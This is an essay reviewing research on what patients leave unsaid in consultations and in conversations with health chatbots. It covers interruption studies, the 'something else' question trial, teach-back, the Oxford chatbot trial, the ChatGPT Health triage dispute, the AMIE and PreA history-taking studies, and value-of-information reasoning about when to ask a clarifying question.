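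The harm from redirection is harder to establish than its frequency. Patients who finished their opening statement expressed an average of 1.30 concerns, compared with 1.17 for the rest. New concerns came up late in 16% of visits with a completed statement and 23% of the others. Either difference could easily be due to chance. Not asking at all made a clearer difference. Late concerns arose in 35% of visits in which the doctor never asked about the patient's concerns, compared with 15% of those in which the doctor did.

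In a study of 70 recorded visits to a community clinic, with patient interviews afterwards, doctors correctly identified 85% of patients' problems when they let the patient finish and 82% when they interrupted, but only 59% when they didn't ask for the patient's concerns in the first five minutes. The doctors who interrupted presumably learned most of what they had missed by asking about it later.

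These studies, often cited to show that listening takes almost no time, may understate how long it would take to let every patient finish. In Marvel and colleagues' visits, patients who finished took only about six seconds longer than those whom the doctor redirected, and Singh Ospina's uninterrupted patients needed a median of six seconds in total. But a doctor has little chance to interrupt someone who stops after six seconds, so the patients who finished probably included many who had little to say. Even so, the visits with completed statements were only 26 seconds longer on average, in appointments of about a quarter of an hour.

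A chatbot can redirect a conversation in Marvel and colleagues' sense, even though it can't interrupt a typed message. ChatGPT's advice on fluids and bland food steered the conversation towards a stomach illness before the patient could say what else was going on.

### Concerns that patients never voice

Patients may leave out important concerns even when nobody interrupts them. For *Patients' Unvoiced Agendas in General Practice Consultations*, Barry and colleagues (2000) interviewed 35 patients in England before each saw one of 20 general practitioners, recorded the consultations, and interviewed patients and doctors afterwards. Only four patients voiced everything on their agenda. Patients usually mentioned symptoms and asked for a diagnosis or a prescription. They were more likely to keep back worries about the possible diagnosis, ideas about the cause, concerns about side effects, and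 a wish not to have a prescription.

Fourteen of the consultations had a poor outcome, such as a misunderstanding or a prescription that the patient did not want or use. In each, the researchers traced at least one problem to something the patient had not said. Nearly all the patients left something out, so finding omissions in these fourteen consultations would prove little by itself. The argument depends on whether the researchers were right about each link, for example that a patient did not take a medicine because of a fear they had never mentioned.

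Goto, Yokoya and colleagues (2015), in *Describing the factors that influence the process of making a shared-agenda*, found similar omissions when they interviewed 15 patients and eight family doctors in Japan. One woman was afraid of losing her job if she talked about her condition. Another patient wanted hospital treatment like his mother's and seemed likely to refuse medicine as an outpatient, but told the doctor none of this. A third avoided questions outside the doctor's specialty for fear of being annoying. Several also had their own explanation for the illness, such as a woman who blamed her numb hands on a birth ten years earlier.

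The vomiting patient's "maybe food poisoning" is an explanation of this kind. The assistant is lucky that the patient included it, because it is a clue to which facts the patient probably considers irrelevant.

Sometimes a patient mentions the important fact but the doctor at first misunderstands it. *Agenda navigation in consultations covering multiple topics* (Guassora, Johansen and Malterud, 2021) analyses a Danish diabetes check-up in which a 43-year-old woman, who had tried to lose weight before, had unexpectedly lost six kilos. Her doctor called this a good development. She agreed that it was nice but said she hoped nothing was wrong. The doctor then asked whether she still had diarrhoea, and they spent over five minutes discussing a change in her bowel habits that had lasted half a year. He persuaded her to accept a referral.

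The weight loss was welcome for someone with diabetes, but together with the diarrhoea it could have been a sign of bowel disease. The doctor recognised this possibility by responding to a mild expression of worry and changing the subject himself. Guassora and colleagues use the case to argue that a doctor who controls the topic is not always overriding the patient. They chose this consultation as a good example, so it cannot show how often doctors notice such hints.

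### "Something else" or "anything else"

Patients who keep concerns to themselves might raise more of them if doctors asked in a better way. *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (Heritage, Robinson and colleagues, 2007) compares two questions that differ by one word. The researchers recruited 20 family doctors in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania, and 224 patients who had come about an acute problem. Each doctor first saw four patients in the usual way. The researchers then randomly assigned the doctors to ask either "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something else". Doctors asked it just after the patient had presented the main problem. Patients had listed their concerns on a form beforehand, so the researchers could check videos of the visits for concerns that were missed.

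The "something" question eliminated 78% of unmet concerns compared with the ordinary visits, while the "anything" question produced no statistically significant improvement. Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes to "something" and 53% to "anything", according to *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which funded the trial. Neither question made visits longer.

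The explanation is that "any" usually occurs in negative sentences, as in "I don't have any pain", while "some" fits positive ones, as in "I have some pain". A patient who hears "anything else?" may therefore think the doctor expects the answer no. Doctors can reinforce this impression. Barnes and Woods describe American doctors who asked for final concerns while typing, looking away or standing up to show the patient out.

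A British trial did not find the same difference. In *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, Leydon, Stuart and colleagues, including John Heritage, randomly assigned 21 general practitioners to ask "Are there any other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?", to ask it with "some" in place of "any", or to consult as usual. The wording had no apparent effect on the number of concerns patients raised.

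However, this trial could hardly have shown a benefit, because only nine of the 252 patients with complete forms left without voicing every concern they had planned to discuss. In about half of the recorded consultations without either question, patients brought up a particular issue or said they had a list before the doctor asked. The British study also included routine appointments and was mainly meant to test whether a larger trial would be practical. The phrase "Are there some other concerns?" also sounds less natural than "Is there something else?", which might have weakened the effect.

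Together, the two trials suggest that doctors can ask about further concerns early in a visit with little downside. "Something" seems a sensible word to use, but the evidence that it works better comes mainly from 20 American doctors.

Barry and colleagues found that nearly all patients left something unsaid, while Leydon and colleagues found that hardly any did. The most likely reason is that they counted different things. Barry's interviews brought out fears, theories and preferences, whereas Leydon's patients wrote down what they planned to discuss. A patient could mention every item on their list and still not say that they fear cancer.

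This also limits what the "something else" question can achieve. In the American trial, it helped patients raise concerns they had already written down, but it didn't bring out more concerns they hadn't listed. The vomiting patient doesn't regard diabetes as a second concern, so when asked "Is there something else?", they might well mention a sore back and still leave out the insulin.

### Zooming in, zooming out and reframing

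Experts outside medicine also have to work out what people need from a poorly formed question. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a Google study of chatbots that ask for context, says that experts "zoom in", "zoom out" or "reframe". It takes this from an earlier Google study, *Zoom in, Zoom out, Reframe* (Freeman, Ruparel and Vardoulakis, 2025).

Freeman and colleagues interviewed 26 people who regularly answer difficult questions from the public. Eleven worked in healthcare, four were lawyers and four were librarians. The others included an electrician, a hotel concierge and a veterinary clinic receptionist. All 26 kept a diary of complex questions before a one-hour interview about how they had responded.

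When a question was clear but too broad, they narrowed it. Visitors to Las Vegas often asked the concierge for the best restaurant on the Strip. She asked what kind of food they wanted before asking about their budget, because the type of food ruled out more restaurants. A travel agent had found that clients dislike stating a budget, so she described a cheaper destination and a luxurious one and adjusted her suggestions to their reactions. Offering contrasting examples is useful when people can't or won't answer a direct question.

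Experts addressed the broader issue when a question was too narrow or rested on a mistaken assumption. A patient with a high white blood cell count had searched the internet and asked whether it could be lymphoma. The doctor explained the risk factors, none of which applied, and went through the patient's history to show which causes were more likely. A prisoner asked his lawyer whether he would win a new trial. The lawyer told him that the more important question was whether he was willing to risk the longer sentence a new trial could bring.

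Staff used reframing when a question didn't show why the person was asking. A patient asked a diabetes nurse, "Will I need insulin forever?" The nurse knew the question might come from a fear of needles, the cost or the side effects, so she asked what had prompted it. The patient was worried about still qualifying for a weight-loss medicine, and the conversation turned to weight. The veterinary receptionist also asked people why they thought they needed to put their pet down. Medicine or surgery could sometimes solve the problem.

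Sayres and colleagues describe the last two strategies differently from the original study. In their summary, experts zoom out to clarify a person's overall goals, and reframe when the intent is ambiguous or the question relies on false assumptions. In the original study, experts corrected assumptions mainly when zooming out, and found the underlying goal when reframing. The original version is more practical because it separates problems the expert can solve by giving information from those that require asking about motive.

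Zooming in suits underspecified requests, while zooming out and reframing suit misframed ones. With the vomiting message, an assistant could zoom out by saying that vomiting can be dangerous for people with diabetes. The patient would then know that the "sugar problem" is relevant and might mention it without being asked.

The study describes these strategies but does not show how well they work. The researchers selected people who could give a good example of a complex question and their response to it, and relied on their descriptions. They did not observe the conversations or interview anyone who had asked a question. A question about motives might irritate a tenant who only wants a clean wall by Saturday.

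### Grounding

Even with the right information, two people need a way to know whether they have understood each other. Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991) is an influential account of this process, called grounding. In grounding, the speaker and listener try to reach the shared belief that the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose.

Each contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. The evidence may be as slight as continued attention or "uh-huh", or as clear as a relevant reply. People look for stronger evidence when accuracy matters more. For example, someone taking down a telephone number often repeats it in full.

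How much evidence of understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. If a patient says "I've been a bit dizzy" while describing a cold, a nod from the clinician may be enough. If the clinician is trying to rule out a stroke, a nod is not enough, because the two people may have different sensations in mind. A patient's nod at "Your tumor is progressing" would also be weak evidence, since about one in five people in Gotlieb and colleagues' survey did not recognise this as bad news.

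Clark and Brennan also argue that people try to keep their joint effort low, and that the medium affects what this effort involves. Face to face, a doctor can see a patient frown halfway through a sentence and stop to explain. A chatbot usually presents its whole reply before the user responds, so a misunderstanding in the first line may affect how the user reads the rest. But the text stays on the screen, so the user can reread it or show it to someone else.

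### Teach-back

In teach-back, the clinician explains one or two points and then asks the patient to say in their own words what they will do. This gives stronger evidence of understanding than a nod. Asking "Do you understand?" is a poor substitute because the easy answer is yes. A nurse might instead say, "I want to be sure I explained that clearly. How will you take these tablets when you get home?" This wording blames any failure on the explanation, which matters to people who are embarrassed about not understanding. If the answer is wrong or incomplete, the nurse explains again in a different way and repeats the check.

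*Closing the Loop* (Schillinger and colleagues, 2003) measured how often doctors check recall or understanding, using recorded visits by patients with diabetes and low health literacy. Doctors introduced at least one new concept in 61 visits, and in 12 of those they checked whether the patient remembered or understood one. They checked recall or understanding for 15 of the 124 new concepts, or about one in eight.

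Patients whose doctor had checked their understanding had about nine times the odds of better blood sugar control. But the 95% confidence interval ran from about 1.1 to 75, a range that includes both almost no association and an implausibly strong one. The study was also observational, and doctors who check may be better doctors in other ways. Visits with a check were not noticeably longer, which weakens the common objection that checking takes too long.

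Systematic reviews provide better but still uneven support. Ha Dinh and colleagues (2016) reviewed 12 studies of teach-back for people with chronic diseases and found improvements in several areas, including knowledge of the disease, adherence to treatment and inhaler technique. Results for self-care and hospital readmission were positive but inconsistent, and there was little evidence that people retained the knowledge or had a better quality of life. Talevski and colleagues (2020) reviewed 20 studies from a wider range of settings, most of which also reported benefits. Some programmes combined teach-back with extra education or follow-up, so it is hard to say how much teach-back itself contributed.

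Teach-back would need some changes in a chat window, where users can copy the advice from the screen. It would be more informative to ask them to apply the advice, with a question such as "What will you do if you still can't keep water down at ten o'clock tonight?" The answer could also show whether they have understood the safety-netting (the advice about what later signs mean they should get help).

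### Checking that the clinician has understood

Teach-back tests whether the patient understood the clinician's message, so a patient can pass it even when the message is wrong for them. Someone with untreated ketoacidosis could perfectly repeat an instruction to rest and take small sips of water. The clinician therefore also needs to check their own understanding of the patient, by saying it back and letting the patient correct it.

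There is less evidence for this second kind of check. Studies of teach-back have measured what patients know and do afterwards, while research on the clinician's side has more often measured whether concerns came up and how patients felt about the visit. For example, the trial in *Written prompts to GPs to elicit patient concerns* found a small increase in one measure of satisfaction among people with self-limiting illnesses. The study of 70 clinic visits is more relevant because it compared the doctor's list of problems with the patient's. But it tested the effect of asking for concerns, and a doctor can list every problem and still have the facts about one of them wrong.

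Checking a patient's understanding is easier to study than drawing out a concern, because the clinician knows the right answer. When a clinician tries to draw out a concern, the patient knows the facts and the clinician knows which of them matter, so neither can easily spot an omission alone.

A summary can help with this if it includes the clinician's assumptions. "You've been sick since last night and you think it's food poisoning" only repeats the message, and the patient would agree with it. "I'm assuming you're otherwise well and don't take any regular medicines. Is that right?" gives the patient something to correct. A tired patient might still say yes without thinking, so it is safer to ask directly about medicines when a wrong assumption could be dangerous.

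## What happens when the public consults a chatbot

A doctor who takes a history can make up for much of what a patient leaves out, but someone who consults a chatbot at home has to decide alone what to mention and what to make of the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a large randomised trial of how well people manage this. The researchers collected the data between 21 August and 14 October 2024, and newer models have since superseded all three that they tested. The trial is therefore better evidence on how people and chatbots exchange information than on what current chatbots can do.

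### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the correct disposition, which is the level of care the person should seek. The five options ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the person's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might point to.

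The researchers, mainly based at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined that the symptoms were their own, looked for help, chose a disposition and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Most did this for two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

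When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right disposition. Overall, participants chose correctly 43% of the time and tended to underestimate the urgency. Even on their own, the models chose the right disposition in only 56.3% of cases.

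The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% arises partly because the models read a complete case written by doctors, whereas participants had to decide what to type. The comparison with the control group is fairer, because both groups had the same scenarios and questions. It suggests that people using chatbots in 2024 were no better at choosing a level of care than people using their usual sources, and were worse at naming a likely cause. The result on the level of care matters more for someone deciding whether to go to hospital.

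### Two points where information was lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly how much was lost before the model made its suggestions and how much afterwards.

| Model | Relevant condition named by the model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in the conversation | Relevant condition in the user's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
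| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

With GPT-4o, the rate of identifying a relevant condition fell by about 29 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least 31 more between the conversation and the user's answer. Llama 3 showed a similar pattern. With Command R+, most of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

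To find out why the models missed conditions in conversation, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several users mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invite an answer about stress and little else. Another appeared to hold back information in order to check the model's suggestions against it later.

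The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, they focused on a single term that had little to do with the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In two others, they first made a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. One reply recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number, although all the participants lived in the UK.

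Bean and colleagues give an extreme case of inconsistent answers to similar messages. Two participants described the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. Only one of them said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a typical sign of such a bleed, so the missing fact may account for some of the difference. The advice to rest was still wrong, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis. GPT-4o could have asked how the headache began, and the scenario contained the answer.

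Users had trouble choosing between the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. They therefore did only slightly better than someone picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions, though a user who could reliably tell which suggestion fitted best would have had less need of the chatbot. Two participants seemed to judge the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

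The participants were well enough to take part in an online study and had nothing at stake beyond a payment of £2.25. Real patients may take more care, and they can draw on experience to answer follow-up questions that a written scenario doesn't cover. They may also be frightened or in pain. The trial cannot show which of these differences matters more.

### The work of describing symptoms

A smaller study shows what users find difficult as they type. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to think aloud while consulting a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Each person worked through two of six fictional scenarios, which covered allergies, insomnia, digestive problems, migraine, diabetes and high blood pressure. The researchers studied metacognitive demands, the effort of monitoring and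 directing one's own thinking.

Nine participants struggled to decide how to begin or which details to give. One of them, who used AI most of the time, wondered whether to start with some symptoms or an entire medical history. Eleven found it hard to describe bodily sensations in words the chatbot would interpret correctly. One said that "uncomfortable" might be enough to describe a feeling in the throat to a person, but that a chatbot seemed to need many more descriptive words. Another clarified dizziness as "not spinning, more like faintness". Clinicians traditionally valued that distinction, although emergency patients in the earlier dizziness research often changed such descriptions within minutes.

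Some participants deliberately left out information. Five first tested whether they could trust the chatbot, for instance by asking "what are migraines?" and comparing the answer with what they already knew. Four avoided personal details and asked only general questions, such as what commonly causes stomach pain. A developer who saw only these messages might conclude that the user wanted a short encyclopedia entry, when the user was still deciding whether to describe a problem.

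Of the people who wanted to give a full account, six typed every relevant symptom they could think of into one long message, and some then noticed that the reply addressed only a few of those symptoms. Four people, all over 65, used the questions doctors usually ask as a checklist, such as when a symptom began and how severe it was. They had apparently learned some of what a medical history should contain from being interviewed by doctors, which younger or healthier users may never have had the chance to do.

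Six participants asked the chatbot to question them. When one such request produced an overwhelming list of questions, the participant asked for one at a time. Four others asked the chatbot to list symptoms so they could say which they had. These users had worked out that recognising a symptom is easier than knowing it is worth mentioning. The same approach would help the vomiting patient, as long as the list included diabetes or insulin.

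Six participants realised partway through the conversation that they had left something out, and most found that adding it late rarely changed the chatbot's explanation. Four started over to make sure that a symptom would be taken into account. Seven were unsure of a date or frequency and often estimated, but some then worried that words like "maybe" would make their problem seem less serious. They wanted the chatbot to confirm what it had understood and tell them what was still missing.

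Eight participants also did not know how to interpret replies that were long blocks of text with no indication of what was most important. One described the risk of starting with the first cause on the list "and then convince myself that that's what it is". Some looked only at headings or the closing summary, and three scanned for words such as "doctor" or "blood test" as a sign that they should act. If people in the Oxford trial read replies in the same way, that would help explain why relevant conditions appeared in conversations but not in final answers.

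With only 15 participants, these counts illustrate the kinds of difficulty people have but are weak evidence of how common each one is. The participants were also describing sensations they had only read about, in text shown on the same screen as the chat. Someone with a real pain can draw on more information but has no prepared text to copy. The participants rated themselves 16 out of 19 on average on a questionnaire about how well they monitor their own thinking, so a user's confidence in managing such a conversation may not predict how hard it will be.

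### Simulated patients and written cases

Trials with human participants are slow and expensive, so researchers often have another language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues checked whether this method would have predicted their results. They gave GPT-4o each scenario and told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and invent no symptoms. It then consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario, for a total of 300 conversations.

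The simulated patients did better than people on both measures, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right disposition in 57.3%. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients were right about the disposition or all ten were wrong.

The simulation was too optimistic, and it was also mostly not useful for predicting which scenarios people would find hard. For dispositions, when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real users scored only about two to three points higher, with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real scores.

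A likely reason is that the simulated patient is given the whole case and writes fluently. It is unlikely to leave out that the headache was sudden, or to ask only about stress, as a real patient might after deciding that stress was the cause. Developers could instruct a simulated patient to omit facts, and a better simulation might predict human results more closely than this 2024 one did. But they would need records of real conversations to know which facts people leave out.

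Models' scores on exam questions were also a poor guide to how well people did when using them. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while people who used it for that scenario scored below 20%.

Newer models' results on written questions therefore need careful interpretation. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. Out of 50 high-risk responses per model, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. A more capable model could reduce both losses in the Oxford trial by asking for missing facts and making one clear recommendation. Scores on written questions do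 not show whether it does so with real users, and Bean and colleagues leave open whether better benchmark results will carry over.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the person needed. The figure attracted wide attention, and other researchers soon questioned how much of it was due to the test rather than the chatbot.

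Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with symptoms and history only and another that added findings such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the message mentioned obstacles to getting care, and whether it included a remark that might sway the assessment, such as a relative playing down the symptoms. This produced 960 messages. ChatGPT Health had to answer each with one of four letters:

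- A: monitor the problem at home.
- B: see a doctor within weeks.
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.
- D: go to the emergency department now.

The 52% figure comes from 64 responses, 33 of which recommended C when the researchers' answer was D. The responses covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, the emergency that the vomiting patient probably has. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other five were in the version of the ketoacidosis case that included laboratory results, where ChatGPT Health identified the condition but treated it as mild enough to wait. It made no such errors in 128 other responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta.

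ChatGPT Health's advice also depended on what the request included. When a case was borderline between two levels of urgency, adding a remark that might sway the assessment raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. Just over half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, though nearly all the recommendations that followed such a remark were still clinically acceptable. In cases that people could safely manage at home, ChatGPT Health recommended a doctor's appointment 95% of the time when it was given only symptoms, and 34% when it was also given test results or examination findings. Most people at home don't have these, so they would often get the more cautious advice.

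Extra information could also be harmful. For one patient who described suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis helpline appeared for all 16 variants of the message. When the researchers added normal blood test results, which are irrelevant to the danger, the banner appeared for none of them.

Reviewers had raised the main objections before publication. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer thought the prompts were unlike anything a real patient would write, questioned the forced choice between letters and worried that there were only four emergency vignettes (two conditions in two versions each). The reviewer later added that the 16 variants of each case made the test look larger than it was, since most variations hardly affected the answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that real users would give less complete information, so performance in practice was unlikely to be better.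 OpenAI told the medical magazine Pulse that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested the objection about format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). The original prompt told the model to rely only on the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a clarifying question. In a first experiment with their own cases, the researchers gave five models the same asthma case and changed only the answer format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

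An early version of the paper concluded from such results that natural conversation restores a model's triage performance. The researchers withdrew that general claim after a second experiment, in which they gave six models the 60 original cases in four formats. For two formats, they rewrote the cases in words a patient might use, without adding or removing facts.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers in the acceptable range | Emergencies under-triaged |
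|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

This time, free text made the scores worse. In the patient-style version of ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical free-text advice was to check glucose and ketones (acids that build up without insulin), get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or couldn't be taken. The researchers used two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to judge the free-text answers. The judges scored only the main recommendation, often as C. When the tested models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D every time.

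Forcing the models to answer with a letter therefore lowered the scores in one experiment and raised them in the other. The effect of the ban on clarifying questions is harder to judge, because nobody replied to the questions the models asked once it was lifted. At least one question appeared in 37% of the patient-style free-text answers, and in 60% of the answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the model did not know. A nurse on a telephone line would wait for the patient's reply before deciding, but neither group of researchers tested what the models would do with a reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with scripted patient replies the most important missing experiment.

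The 52% depends too heavily on one asthma case to be a usable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, and even the correct answer to that case is disputable. A doctor who reviewed some of the replication's answers thought C was appropriate and safe for the version with symptoms only, in which the patient can still speak in full sentences after four doses of an inhaler. But the replication doesn't show that ChatGPT Health catches emergencies reliably, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it. They tested other models, and used only one variant of each case. On those variants, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one emergency out of four.

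The conditional answers also deserve less credit than a clinician might give them. "Go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" is sound advice for someone who reads it, has a meter and understands the result. The Oxford participants often failed to carry even the name of a medical condition from the conversation into their answer, so some users would probably miss the "if" in the advice. But an answer of just the letter D would send some people to hospital unnecessarily and without an explanation.

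Both groups also skipped the step that is hardest for the vomiting patient, because they stated from the start of their ketoacidosis cases that the person had type 1 diabetes. Ramaswamy and colleagues may be right that real users would do worse because they leave out such facts, but a chatbot that asked for those facts could do better than one that had to answer immediately.

### Interviewing patients before an appointment

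Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a chatbot that asks about those facts, has now interviewed real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested it at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025 (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, *The Lancet*, October 2026). Patients with urgent but non-emergency appointments chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, and their doctors received the transcript and a summary.

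AMIE runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 models and follows much the same stages as a clinician taking a history. It keeps a running summary of the case and lists of possible diagnoses and missing information, which it uses to choose its next question. Before suggesting any diagnoses, it summarises the case for the patient and invites corrections. AMIE mostly led the conversation, whereas patients in the Oxford trial had to lead it themselves.

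Of 114 patients who began, 100 completed the chat and 98 also attended their appointment. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the eventual diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). The diagnosis was among the first three in 75% of cases and at the top in 56%. Three doctors determined the eventual diagnosis from each patient's records eight weeks later, without seeing AMIE's suggestions.

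The 90% is most comparable to the 66% to 73% of Oxford conversations that mentioned a relevant condition. It is not comparable to the 34.5%, which measures what users concluded, because Brodeur and colleagues did not test which diagnosis their patients took away from AMIE's list. The 90% may also be somewhat too high. The patient's own doctor had usually been able to read the list before the visit, and in 52 cases the final diagnosis was presumptive, with no test to confirm it. Where the doctor's judgement followed the chatbot's, the two would agree even if both were wrong.

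A physician watched every chat live by screen-sharing and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any mistakes. The physician was to step in if there was a risk of harm, if the chat caused serious distress or if the patient asked to stop, but no chat required this. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, a doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because a possible cancer diagnosis had made the patient anxious. AMIE made something up in one conversation, and clinical information had to be added in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that the supervising physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats and that Google's parent company funded the study.

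The absence of safety stops is reassuring about these patients, but the clinic had already screened out people who needed emergency care. The researchers also excluded anyone who was pregnant or had a mental health complaint, and required patients to speak mainly English and use a computer instead of a phone. More than half of the participants described themselves as highly confident with medical forms. The vomiting patient, typing late at night with nobody watching, is well outside this group.

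For two of the excluded patients, the reason recorded for the appointment differed from what they really wanted to discuss. During the chat, one turned out to have a concern related to pregnancy and the other a concern about mental health. AMIE's questions, or simply the chance to write freely, brought out these concerns. The study protocol then required the researchers to exclude both patients, so the results do not show how well AMIE would have handled them.

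Schaekermann (2026) announced the results for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The study had no comparison group of patients who saw their doctor without a chatbot or filled in an ordinary questionnaire, so it cannot show that the chatbot improved those relationships. In surveys covering 44 visits, doctors who had read the transcript said it helped them prepare in 33, though a good paper form might have helped too. The researchers say the evidence does not yet support using the system on its own for diagnosis, triage or treatment.

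*Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a larger trial in China that did have a comparison group. Researchers randomised 2,138 people at two centres to test PreA, a chatbot that takes a medical history and writes a report for a specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA without help from staff, and 4.41 minutes when they hadn't used it. Patients and their companions rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5 with PreA and 3.44 without.

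The better ratings make it less likely that consultations were shorter because doctors listened less. Patients also spent about three and a half minutes in the chat, so they spent more time in total describing their problem. The comparison group's reports contained only age and sex, so they were easy to improve on, and PreA also suggested diagnoses and tests. Still, most of the doctors who found PreA useful named the history among its most valuable features. Like AMIE, PreA passed its findings to a doctor who could question the patient again, a safeguard that people who consult a chatbot at home do not have.

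## When a clarifying question is worth asking

AMIE and PreA could ask one question after another because their patients had set aside time before an appointment. Someone who types a message late at night may answer one question or close the window, so an assistant has to judge whether a question is worth asking. Decision theory has a measure for this called the value of information.

### The value of information

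The value of information is how much an answer is expected to improve the decision that follows. It equals the expected loss of the best action now, minus the expected loss of the best action after the answer. An expected loss is the average harm across everyone who might have sent the same message. For a question q:

V(q) = min L(a) − Σ P(y) × min L(a | y)

L(a) is the expected loss of action a given what is known now, and L(a | y) is its expected loss after the user gives answer y. Each minimum is the expected loss of the best available action, and the sum weights each possible answer by its probability, P(y). The question is worth asking if V(q) exceeds the burden it places on the user.

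Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model apply this rule at every turn. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might mean, simulates possible answers to several questions, and re-estimates the probabilities after each answer. It then asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it. If no question is worth that burden, it acts.

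In theory V(q) is never negative, because an assistant could ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an assistant that updates its beliefs correctly and has the same actions available before and after the answer. Real chatbots can fail to update correctly. A model that fixes on an irrelevant detail, as happened twice in the Oxford trial, may give worse advice after learning more.

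A clarifying question has no value (V(q) = 0) if every possible answer leads to the same action. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, laboratory tests are likewise useful only if the result is likely to influence how doctors manage the patient.

### The vomiting message as a calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 3% of messages like "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" come from someone with an urgent problem. On an arbitrary scale, advising that person to stay at home causes 100 units of harm, sending someone with a harmless illness to urgent care causes 5, and correct advice causes none. Advising everyone to stay at home has an expected harm of 0.03 × 100 = 3.0, compared with 0.97 × 5 = 4.85 for sending everyone to urgent care, so an assistant that knows nothing more should advise staying at home.

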